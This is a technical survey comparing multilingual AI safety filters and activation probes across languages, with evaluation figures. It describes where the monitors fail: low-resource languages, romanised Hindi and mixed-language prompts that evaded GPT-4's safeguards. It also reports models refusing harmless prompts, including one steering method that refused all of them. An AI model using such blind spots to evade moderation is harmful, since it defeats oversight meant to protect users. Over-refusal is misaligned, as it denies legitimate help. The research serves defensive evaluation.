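Guard models often support far more languages than anyone has tested them in. The Qwen team says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but tested it on prompts in 40 and on responses in 17. In both tests, the guard usually does better in English than in less common languages, and the gap is widest for the smallest model. Tests written by native speakers show larger gaps, even in Arabic, which is widely spoken.

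### Training data by language

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* breaks down the training data by language only for the full-text version. Of about 1.19 million examples, 26.6% are in Chinese and 21.9% in English. Eleven other languages, from Korean (9.9%) to Thai (2.5%), make up 46.8%, and the remaining languages account for 4.6%.

Safety data is scarce outside English and Chinese, so the team used its own translation model to put existing examples into 15 more languages. The team checked the translations with automatic filters and by reading random samples. The report doesn't give the translated share for each language. With English and Chinese, that makes 17 languages, so the guard's training data probably included few or no safety examples in most of its 119 languages. In those languages, the guard has to rely on what its base model, Qwen3, learned from ordinary text.

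Training on at least some multilingual data clearly helps. In the Qwen team's test, WildGuard, which was trained on English data, has an F1 of 0.939 on English prompts, 0.173 on Arabic prompts and an average of 0.375 in the 30 least-covered languages. But a language's share of the training data predicts its score poorly. Indonesian makes up 5.4% of Qwen3Guard's training data and French 3.0%, yet the largest streaming model scores 0.755 in Indonesian and 0.913 in French.

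### The cost of streaming outside English

The prompt test uses RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in many languages. The response test uses PolyGuardPrompts, which contains the same 1,709 conversations in 17 languages. The table shows F1 scores in strict mode, which counts "controversial" text as unsafe.

| Qwen3Guard model | Prompts, English | Prompts, Chinese | Prompts, 30 other languages | Responses, English | Responses, 8 other languages |
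|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, full-text | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.722 | 0.757 | 0.728 |
| 0.6B, streaming | 0.911 | 0.803 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.688 |
| 4B, full-text | 0.916 | 0.884 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.775 |
| 4B, streaming | 0.929 | 0.788 | 0.796 | 0.761 | 0.746 |
| 8B, full-text | 0.921 | 0.906 | 0.839 | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| 8B, streaming | 0.926 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.766 | 0.743 |

The smallest model's streaming version scores slightly higher than its full-text version on English prompts, but 0.107 lower in the 30 other languages. The drop in those languages is only 0.020 for the 8-billion-parameter model and almost zero for the middle-sized one. An operator who picks the smallest model to save money and tests it only in English would miss the drop in other languages.

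The prompt head has the whole prompt, so this loss must come from differences between the versions other than missing text, such as their training.

The two larger streaming models lose about 0.10 on Chinese prompts, even though Chinese is the best-represented language in the training data. The loss doesn't seem to reflect a general weakness in Chinese, because the largest streaming model stays within 0.04 of its full-text version on Chinese translations of two English prompt collections, and within about 0.01 on Chinese responses.

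The response test is better evidence about token-by-token filtering than the prompt test, and it shows smaller gaps between English and other languages. On responses, the smallest streaming model scores 0.073 lower in the eight other languages than in English, and the largest scores 0.023 lower. On prompts, the gaps are 0.296 and 0.107. The response gaps are smaller partly because of the languages tested, which are Czech, Dutch, German, Hindi, Polish, Portuguese, Swedish and Thai. Six of these are well-resourced European languages, which dominate the average and could hide a poor result in Hindi or Thai.

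The choice of mode also matters more outside English. Switching the largest streaming model to loose mode lowers its F1 from 0.926 to 0.701 in English and from 0.819 to 0.520 in the 30 other languages. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a competing guard, reports that the full-text 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard drops from 0.841 on PolyGuardPrompts to 0.520 on RTP-LX. That comparison used loose mode, so the drop does not show that the model collapses on harder multilingual text. In strict mode, the Qwen team's own average for the same model on RTP-LX is 0.850, not far below the best SingGuard model's 0.894.

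RTP-LX also measures only a narrow kind of harm, since it consists of stand-alone insults, slurs and attacks on identity. Lenin and colleagues left it out of their evaluation for that reason. Their rules count a rude response as safe if it gives no harmful help, so a low score on RTP-LX may reflect a different definition of harm as well as a poor grasp of the language.

### Hindi and Thai in HaloGuard 2.0

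The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0, a separate streaming guard from Lenin and colleagues, was trained on about 1.06 million responses in 17 languages. It averages an F1 of 0.831 on the PolyGuardPrompts responses, compared with 0.758 for the best streaming Qwen3Guard model. The results are less even across language groups.

| Languages | Harmful responses missed | Safe responses flagged | F1 |
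|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% | 0.871 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8% | 5.2% | 0.855 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5% | 6.0% | 0.831 |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% | 0.827 |
| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% | 0.739 |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% | 0.642 |

About 284 of the 1,709 responses in each language are harmful, and the guard misses roughly 63 of them in Hindi and 13 in English. It also flags about 182 safe Hindi responses, which make up 45% of its Hindi flags. Both kinds of error are more common in Hindi than in English, whereas uniformly lower scores would have increased misses but reduced false alarms. The guard must therefore be worse at telling harmful responses from safe ones in Hindi, and a new threshold alone wouldn't fix that.

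The 17.6-point difference between Hindi and English is too large to be chance. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, calculated how far apart the best and worst languages would appear if a filter worked equally well in all of them. With a true error rate of 10%, 20 languages and 200 to 400 cases in each, the expected gap is about 6 to 8 percentage points. But the guard's slightly higher F1 in Spanish (0.884) than in English is very weak evidence that it works better in Spanish.

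The overall lead over Qwen3Guard is less certain. Before the corrective stage of training, the multilingual guard averaged only 0.649, below even the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard at 0.706. Lenin and colleagues then generated new corrective examples from the guard's failures on PolyGuardPrompts. Because these examples targeted the guard's weaknesses on this test, it may do less well on other multilingual text.

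An average F1 score can also hide whether a guard tends to miss harmful text or flag safe text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the team's earlier guard for prompts, whose smaller version has an F1 of 0.662 in Hindi, close to the newer guard's 0.642 on responses. This smaller version misses only 5.8% of harmful Hindi prompts but flags 68.5% of safe ones. In Thai, it flags 62.7% of safe prompts. The version with five times as many parameters still flags 60.7% of safe prompts in Hindi and 52.6% in Thai. A Hindi speaker would find the earlier guard unusable because it flags so many safe prompts, while the newer one would let harmful responses through.

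### What translated data leaves out

Most multilingual safety data is translated from English. PolyGuardPrompts combines some natural multilingual conversations with human-checked machine translations of an English data set. *AprielGuard* (2025) extends English tests to other languages entirely by machine translation, citing a shortage of good multilingual tests. It covers French, Canadian French, German, Japanese, Dutch, Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Italian, all well resourced.

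Translating the same conversations into every language makes scores easier to compare, because a difference can't come from one language having easier conversations. But the translations may not resemble what people write. The HaloGuard team found that language models tend to turn slang and terse requests into polished, formal sentences. The team instructs its translation model to keep the original tone and to write Hindi in Devanagari script. This excludes Hindi written in Latin letters, which many people use online, from the translated training data.

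Errors are also harder to catch in languages with little data. The HaloGuard team tried an automatic check on 30 Amharic translations of harmful prompts, and it rejected 29 that other checks and a manual review found accurate. The team turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. In another case, a model refused in Swahili to translate a request. The filter for refusals looked for English phrases, so it missed this one, and the refusal entered the data labeled as harmless.

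Training on translated data can cause a guard to associate a writing system with harm. An early version of HaloGuard's training data included translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. The resulting guard rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The team then translated each harmful prompt together with a harmless counterpart. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, as the Hindi and Thai false alarms show.

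It is less clear how much poor translation distorts the test results. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in its measure of how safety differs between languages. English was the least safe language for 22 of the model configurations it tested, the opposite of what one would expect if awkward translations were confusing the models. These results concern chatbots' own behaviour rather than filters. They also can't show the effect of harms missing from the English originals, which even a good translation would leave out.

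*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that translation is still the main way to build safety data sets and that it often misses harm rooted in a particular culture. In one of those studies, an open model from OpenAI gave Hausa speakers answers that described toxic local products as safe for people. A test translated from English is unlikely to cover those products or to include a slur that exists only in Hausa.

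A local definition of harm changes how the guards rank on the Qwen team's test of politically sensitive Chinese text. The largest full-text Qwen3Guard scores 0.886 on the test's prompts, while the seven rival guards score between 0.057 and 0.483. About 61% of these prompts count as harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would score 0.76, higher than all seven rivals. WildGuard, one of the rivals, scores 0.820 on Chinese translations of its own English test prompts, so the low scores may not come from reading Chinese badly. The Qwen team wrote both the test and the rules its guard follows, so the result mostly shows that the other developers have different rules.

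Local training data can help with such gaps. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore trained on local categories of harm and on Singlish, a variety of English mixed with words from other local languages. It outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 tests. Adding naively translated training data made it worse.

Another study in the review found that, for most low-resource languages, translating text into English and then classifying it works better than using a multilingual classifier. Translating first would often force a streaming filter to wait for the end of a sentence, because the beginning can't be translated correctly without it.

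### Tests by native speakers

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open filters on HateCheck and its multilingual version, which contain messages in 11 languages that native speakers wrote or validated. The hateful messages they compared are implicit, with no slurs, swearing or open insults. The harmless ones resemble hate speech on the surface, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The table shows results in five of the languages for the full-text 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, counting only "unsafe" as a flag.

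| Language | Implicit hate missed | Harmless messages flagged | AUROC | Native speakers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 30.5% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Mandarin | 24.3% | 23.0% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 19.9% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The last column shows individual annotators' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful messages and the share of harmless messages they judged correctly. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, the guard is little better than chance at ranking hateful messages above harmless ones, while native speakers tell them apart well. A lower threshold would catch more hate but flag many more harmless messages. When Sabadin and colleagues tried the smaller Qwen3Guard in strict mode, it flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless messages in ten languages and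 68% in Hindi.

A larger model helped mainly where the smaller one already worked fairly well. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised the average AUROC from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54. On RTP-LX, by contrast, the larger model closed much of the gap between English and other languages.

The Arabic result is more surprising, because the same 8-billion-parameter model scores almost as well in Arabic as in English on the other tests. Its F1 is 0.884 in Arabic and 0.921 in English on RTP-LX prompts, and 0.772 and 0.784 on PolyGuardPrompts responses. But the tests differ in content as well as in who wrote them. Implicit hate is harder to recognise than open insults or instructions for a crime, so the result doesn't prove that translation hid the weakness.

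Romanised Hindi also shows why false alarms alone are a poor measure of fairness. The guard misses most of the hate in romanised Hindi, but it also flags the smallest share of harmless messages of the 11 languages, so a report that gave only false alarms would make romanised Hindi speakers look the best treated. A multilingual toxicity classifier in the same study missed only 18.6% of the implicit hate in romanised Hindi, but flagged 57.7% of the harmless messages.

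These figures don't measure how well a streaming filter performs on chatbot responses, because Sabadin and colleagues gave the guards single messages as if they were user prompts, which is outside the guards' intended task. The hateful messages in each language come from only about 20 templates. All three researchers are affiliated with a company that sells a different approach to moderation, although the test messages and the filters are public. None of the 11 languages is low-resource, so gaps may be larger in languages that are.

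There is little direct evidence about responses in low-resource languages. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compares a Qwen guard's verdicts with human labels on responses to 50 harmful prompts in each of four languages. They agreed on every response in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. With only 50 responses, the true figure for Swahili could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. The human labellers read the responses in Korean translation, so some of the disagreement may also come from the translations.

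More safety tests from native speakers now exist. Lemofouet and colleagues list tests for Southeast Asian languages, Indic languages, Indonesian and Kazakh, many of them built around local harms, and note that African languages have fewer. Neither the Qwen team nor Lenin and colleagues report results on these tests.

Mixed-language text has even less coverage. All the training examples for HaloGuard 2.0 are in a single language, and Lenin and colleagues say it only partly covers text that switches between languages. In one study that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed, prompts that mixed languages got past GPT-4's safeguards in 40% of cases. This result concerns an older chatbot's refusals, but it suggests that developers should test filters on such text too.

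### Stopping points

No one appears to have published measurements of how early a streaming filter stops harmful responses in different languages. The Qwen team gives one overall figure for its 813 responses with marked sentences. PolyGuardPrompts has one label per response, so it can show whether a filter stopped a Hindi response but not whether it did so in time.

Training may make detection timing worse outside English. Lenin and colleagues had no onset labels for other languages, so they trained the multilingual HaloGuard with every token of an unsafe response labelled unsafe, including any harmless opening. Similar labels led their first English guard to base its scores on the prompt instead of the answer. A multilingual guard that did the same could get a good F1 while cutting off harmless openings.

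Tokens are also a poor unit for comparing languages. Lemofouet and colleagues note that tokenizers often break words into more pieces in languages with complex word forms or less common scripts. Suppose the same answer takes 1,000 tokens in English and 3,000 in another language, and a filter wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless tokens in both, with independent errors. It would stop 9.5% of the harmless answers in English and 26% in the other language. But a delay of 128 tokens would expose an English reader to three times as much harmful text as a reader of the other language. A fair test would have native speakers mark where the harm begins and measure the delay in words or sentences.

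## Whether the internal signal of harm carries over between languages

Developers who build a probe for a chatbot often have labelled examples only in English and a few other widely written languages. The probe is useful in other languages only if harmful text produces similar activations in them. In June 2026, Aziz and colleagues concluded that the activations are largely similar across languages, and that a few examples in the new language can correct the threshold. In September, Balani and Panda reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, after testing harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

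Earlier results were encouraging. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) looked for the layer of Llama 3.3 70B where a sentence and its translation have the most similar activations. The measure was the average cosine similarity between English sentences and their translations, minus the average for unrelated sentences, and it was highest at layer 57. A small neural network using that layer's activations classified 86% of prompts correctly across 53 languages, although it was trained on only about half of those languages. But some of the test sets, such as MultiJail, contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them doesn't measure false alarms.

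### Refusals fall, but the ranking survives

Aziz and colleagues first measured how often three chatbots refuse harmful prompts. The low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

| Harmful prompts refused | 10 high-resource languages | 7 mid-resource languages | 6 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
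| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| **Average** | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

By contrast, refusals of harmless prompts rose from about 1% in the high-resource languages to about 10% in the low-resource ones. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals there did not distinguish between the two.

The researchers then computed the direction from the average activations of harmless prompts to those of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, and scored every prompt by how far its last-token activations lie along that direction. The score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, but harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages. When the researchers added the direction to Qwen's activations, the model refused many of the harmful prompts it had previously failed to refuse,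 though the direction had to be added more strongly for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones.

Aziz and colleagues therefore attribute many of the failures to a signal that is present but too weak to cause a refusal. They claim only to rule out a complete absence of the signal in those cases, so the signal could still be worse in some languages than in others.

### A fixed threshold on shifted scores

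Suppose the scores for harmful and harmless prompts both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In English, harmful prompts average 4 and harmless ones 0, and the developer sets the threshold halfway, at 2. In a second language, the averages are 1.5 and −1.

| | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, threshold 2 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
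| Second language, threshold 2 | 0.961 | 30.9% | 0.1% |
| Second language, threshold 0.25 | 0.961 | 89.4% | 10.6% |

In the second language, harmful text still mostly ranks above harmless text, but the English threshold misses more than two-thirds of the harm. Moving the threshold catches most of what was missed. Error rates stay higher than in English because the average scores for harmful and harmless text are 2.5 apart instead of 4.

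Much less performance can be recovered when the AUROC is 0.85. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between their averages would catch 77% of harmful prompts but also flag 23% of harmless ones, which is too many for a public chatbot.

### The few-shot gate

Aziz and colleagues turned this finding into a way of restoring refusals, which they call a few-shot latent gate:

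1. Compute a direction from harmless to harmful prompts in each of the ten high-resource languages. The ten directions together define a ten-dimensional space.
2. Describe each prompt by its ten coordinates in this space, and train a logistic classifier on the high-resource examples plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language.
3. Choose a threshold using the same examples.
4. Score each new prompt once. If the score is above the threshold, add the high-resource harm direction to the activations while the model writes. Otherwise, take that direction out, which makes a mistaken refusal less likely.

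The amount to add is the upper quartile of harmful scores in the high-resource languages minus the lower quartile of harmless scores. If these quartiles are 5 and −1, the gate adds 6 units of the direction.

The researchers measure success by selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. The table gives averages over the three models and six low-resource languages. CAST is the gated steering method of Lee and colleagues, and AdaSteer varies the steering strength from prompt to prompt. Both used the same training data as the full gate.

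| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| Gate, high-resource examples only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| Gate, with 32 + 32 target-language examples | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

CAST is a weak baseline here because it did no better than the unmodified models, so the 20.5-point improvement over the unmodified models is the more useful figure. That improvement also depends on the model. The gate lowered Llama's selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0 without target-language examples, but raised it to 41.5 with them.

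Some of the remaining failures matter for steering but not for a filter. With the full gate, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages, but Qwen refused only 63%. In Amharic, the classifier also flagged 84%, but Qwen refused only 32%. A filter that stopped the response whenever the classifier flagged a prompt would have caught 84% of the harmful low-resource-language prompts for Qwen, 91% for Gemma and 68% for Llama. It would also stop every harmless prompt that the classifier flags. The number of harmless prompts refused doesn't show how many were flagged, because the model can answer a flagged prompt anyway.

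Aziz and colleagues also report that the gate left scores on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, almost unchanged. But the test could hardly have detected any damage, because guessing gives 25% and Qwen scored only 26.2% in Amharic and 26.9% in Swahili before steering. These scores suggest the simpler explanation that harm signals are weak in such languages because the model doesn't understand much of the text.

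Calibrating on one low-resource language sometimes helped with the others. Gemma's average F1 was 0.912 when the calibration examples and the test were in the same language and 0.908 when they were in different languages. Llama's dropped from 0.804 to 0.628, so an operator can't count on calibration in one language to work in another.

The classifiers also did well on harmful prompts from other collections, including IndoSafety, where the gate missed about 5% of them. Native speakers helped write or edit the IndoSafety prompts, which are in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. Prompts involving privacy leaks and misleading information were harder for the classifiers to detect than direct requests for help with a crime. The harmless prompts in all these tests still came from Alpaca, and in the English studies, using Alpaca made probes look better than they were.

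### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Balani and Panda trained linear probes in two settings. In the easy one, the probe had to separate AdvBench's harmful prompts from Alpaca's instructions. In the hard one, it had to separate XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe ones, which use similar wording. (One passage in the paper calls the unsafe prompts safe, probably by mistake.) The researchers trained both probes only on English and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. The table shows AUROC on Qwen2.5 7B and on Aya Expanse 8B, a second open model.

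| Language | Tier | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | mid | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | mid | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
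| Hindi | mid | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The results in the easy column match those of Aziz and colleagues. The hard column shows a problem that changing the threshold can't fix. If the scores for harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags 1% of the lookalikes, an AUROC of 0.997 means catching about 94% of harmful prompts. An AUROC of 0.79 means catching about 12%, and 0.56 means under 2%.

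These results are consistent with the narrow claim that some harm information survives across languages. The probe is still well above chance in Swahili and Telugu, but in Amharic on Qwen the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.496 to 0.601, which includes chance, so there may be no signal left to detect. The results also weaken the case for repairing a filter with a handful of examples, because the gate refused 12.7% of plainly harmless prompts and may refuse a far larger share of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

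Neither team ran the gate on XSTest prompts in Swahili and Amharic, which would be the direct test. The gate has two advantages over Balani and Panda's probe, since its training covers ten languages and includes some examples in the target language. If those examples included hard negatives, the gate might do considerably better.

### What else could explain the drop

Besides their harmless prompts, the two settings also differ in where their harmful prompts and the probes' training sets come from. Balani and Panda also read each probe at the layer that worked best in English. On Qwen, which has 28 layers, that was layer 13 for the easy prompts and layer 23 for the hard ones. A late layer may work well in English but carry over badly to other languages. Scores for the hard probe at several middle layers would show how much of the drop comes from the choice of layer.

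A second weakness is that the test prompts are translations of the training prompts. On Qwen, the probe has 3,584 weights and only 450 training examples, so it can fit the training set perfectly, partly by learning quirks of individual prompts. If a French translation produces nearly the same activations as the English original, those quirks still help the probe, and the French score of 0.993 may be too high. The quirks would help less in Swahili, so some of the gap between French and Swahili could come from losing that help rather than from losing information about harm. The English scores avoid this problem because Balani and Panda computed them on prompts held out of training. A fairer test would train on some of the English prompts and test only on translations of the others. The low-resource scores could well be even lower on such a test.

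Poor translation is the most obvious alternative explanation for the drop in AUROC. To check it, the researchers translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, a score based on matching short character sequences. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but AUROC on Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Across the nine languages, resource tier still correlated with the drop after adjusting for chrF (0.70 on Qwen and 0.71 on Aya, both only just statistically significant).

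Back-translation is a poor check for XSTest, where a prompt is often harmless only because a word has a second meaning. Suppose the translator renders "How do I kill a Python process?" with the Telugu verb for killing an animal. Translating it back can return the original English sentence, and so a perfect chrF score, even though the Telugu question is nonsense or sounds violent. Native speakers would have to read the translations to rule this out.

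The number of tokens could matter too. For each word of the English original, Qwen's tokenizer uses about 8.2 tokens in Telugu, 5.2 in Amharic and 1.07 in Mandarin. A high count may spread a word's meaning over many fragments and weaken the signal at the last token. When the analysis adjusts for token count as well as chrF, the correlation between resource tier and the drop in AUROC falls to 0.28 on Qwen and 0.42 on Aya, and neither is statistically significant. Token count alone correlates with the drop at 0.59 on Qwen and 0.72 on Aya, but only the Aya figure is significant, and neither is after adjustment for chrF and tier. Hindi takes about as many tokens as Amharic on Qwen, but its AUROC falls by only 0.069.

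Nine languages are too few to separate these causes, especially since only three show a large drop. The drop is probably not due to chance, because it is large in all three and similar on two models. The cause matters to an operator mainly if bad translations are responsible, since the probe may then work better on text that Telugu speakers actually write.

### Evidence from more languages

In October, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Qwen2.5 14B complied with 5% of harmful prompts in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

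Ivanova measured how well harmful and harmless prompts form separate groups with the silhouette score:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a prompt's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. The average score was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. A score of 0.046 means the other group is only about 5% further away than the prompt's own group. The groups overlap this much even though the harmless prompts are the easy ones from Alpaca.

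A low silhouette score doesn't prove that a probe would fail, though. The score is based on distances across thousands of activations, most of which have nothing to do with harm, while a probe needs only one direction in which the groups differ. Ivanova's result is consistent with either a weak signal or a clear signal obscured by other variation.

The harm signal may also appear at different layers in different languages. At layer 30, which Ivanova used for English, the Bashkir harm direction was almost at right angles to the English one. The two were more similar at layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik direction matched the English one best at layers 20 to 25. A filter that reads one layer chosen for English could therefore miss the signal in these languages. A probe that reads all layers, like the one Cunningham and colleagues built, might not, but no one appears to have tested one in such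 languages.

Changing the English direction affected refusals in every language Ivanova tested, whereas the directions from Bashkir and Tajik had weaker and less consistent effects. A developer with little data in the target language is therefore probably better off using a direction from a well-resourced language than deriving a new one. Aziz and colleagues found the same when they had only a few labelled examples.

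Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, are more pessimistic. They worked with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations. For each language, they took the difference r between the average harmful and the average harmless prompt, and calculated how much of the English difference it reproduces:

retained share = (r_English · r_target) / (r_English · r_English)

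If r_English is (10, 0) and r_target is (0.8, 6), the retained share is 8 / 100, or 8%. In this example, harmful and harmless prompts still differ a lot in the target language, but mostly in a direction that an English probe doesn't measure. A probe trained on target-language prompts could still work.

In the layer-16 results for Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the retained share was below 10% in every case except Swahili on Llama, where it was 27%. Several values were negative, including Swahili on Qwen2.5 at −1.1%. This seems to conflict with the 0.991 that Balani and Panda's easy probe reached in Swahili on a Qwen2.5 model. The most likely reason is that the teams used different prompts and so derived different English directions. A difference between two averages also captures topic, length and grammar, and there may be no single English harm signal to carry over. The retained share also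 doesn't measure accuracy, since a small difference can be enough for a filter if the scores vary little.

The native speakers also rewrote the harmful prompts to fit local life and ways of speaking, but this had no consistent effect on the retained share. On Qwen2.5 in Hausa, the share was 1.0% for the literal translations and −2.2% for the adapted ones, while on Llama in Swahili it stayed at about 27%. The literal and adapted prompts produced nearly parallel differences in every case, so the language seems to have mattered more than the cultural setting.

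A lack of training data doesn't explain every failure. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, presented at ICML 2026, describes steering models with an English refusal direction. This steering restored refusals in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa but failed in Arabic on all four models tested, although Arabic has far more text online than any of the other four languages. On one model, the main version of the method also made it refuse every harmless prompt.

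A change of language may be only a minor problem when the new language is widely written. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, a broader target than harm. In a five-week project, Wiryadi (2026) translated the test sets into Indonesian and ran such probes without retraining. AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. It fell much more, by between 6% and 13%, when the probes went from synthetic conversations to realistic ones.

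### Sparse autoencoder features across languages

SAE features show in more detail what carries over, because a developer can check whether the same feature responds to harm in two languages. For *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen team did this with toxic and clean texts in 13 languages. For each feature, they calculated the share of toxic texts in which it was active and subtracted the share of clean ones. They kept the features with the largest differences, ten at most, and flagged a text if any of them was active at any token.

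In English, this simple rule had an F1 above 0.90 on both models tested. Half the test texts were toxic, so flagging every text would have scored 0.667. The English features also worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French. They worked much less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. The larger model did better than the smaller one.

Distance from English is a plausible reason that Chinese is hard for Qwen models, since scarce training data can't be the cause. The Qwen team found that closely related languages share more toxic features. The texts also differ between languages, so some test sets may be harder or use a different standard of toxicity.

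Finding new features for each language doesn't take much data. With a tenth of the labelled texts, the rule kept about 99% of its performance on average. An operator with a few hundred labelled Arabic texts would probably do better choosing Arabic features than reusing the English ones. Using the best feature from each of several layers also helped, mostly in the harder languages.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 models, using toxicity data in five well-resourced languages. Classifiers trained on English had F1 scores 15% to 20% lower in other languages than classifiers trained on those languages. Translating the text into English first did no better than training in the original language.

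In the same study, SAE features scored about 0.05 higher than a probe on the raw activations. But Gallifant and colleagues summed the SAE features over all the tokens and gave the probe only the last token's activations, so the comparison doesn't show that SAE features carry over better between languages.

The layers that best predict harm may not be the ones where languages share the most features. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied three models in eight languages, none of them low-resource. In each layer, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful response from the model and the five that best predicted a harmless one. The predictions were mostly strongest in late layers. Languages shared the most features in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, and in the late layers of Qwen.

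English shared the fewest features with other languages in the late layers of all three models. This makes Balani and Panda's use of layer 23 look risky, since Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied the same Qwen model and count that layer as late. But the English probe still scored 0.96 or more at that layer in Arabic, Mandarin and Vietnamese, so feature overlap can't fully determine how well a probe works across languages. Two languages can also have different top-five features and still share many weaker ones.

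The data used to train the SAE may also matter. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that an SAE trained only on English text represents features of other languages weakly or loses them. The paper is about steering a model towards a chosen language, but a filter that adds up SAE features would have the same problem. However, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports features specific to single languages, which identified a text's language about as well as a standard tool. A filter could use such features to pick a threshold for each language.

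### What prompts can't show about responses

None of these studies tested whether a filter can detect harm in a response as the model writes it. Most of them read only the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request, but a streaming filter has to score every token of the answer. In languages like Telugu, many tokens end partway through a word, because Qwen needs about eight tokens for the equivalent of one English word. A probe that works at the end of a complete prompt may give erratic scores partway through a word. The Qwen team's rule is the closest to a streaming filter because any token can trigger it, but it was run on existing texts rather than on a model's own output.

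Responses may also be easier to classify than prompts, as Schwarz's English results suggest, but whether this is true in Swahili is unknown.

A model may also answer in a different language from the prompt. Native speakers who read the outputs for Oppong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 sometimes answered Twi prompts in French, Wolof or Yoruba, and corrupted the Amharic script. A filter that chooses its threshold by the prompt's language would then apply the Twi threshold to a French answer. Some answers that comply with a harmful request will also be too garbled to help anyone, so researchers need speakers of the language to decide which responses a filter should have stopped.

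Setting the threshold would take more data than the prompt studies suggest. Aziz and colleagues could find a useful threshold with one or two examples of each kind because they wanted the best F1, not a very low false alarm rate. With Schirmer and colleagues' method, 32 safe responses can't guarantee a false alarm rate below about 3%, even if none triggers the filter. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.1%, an operator needs at least 999 safe responses in each language, some of which should be harmless answers about dangerous subjects.

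## Specialised fields where training data is scarce

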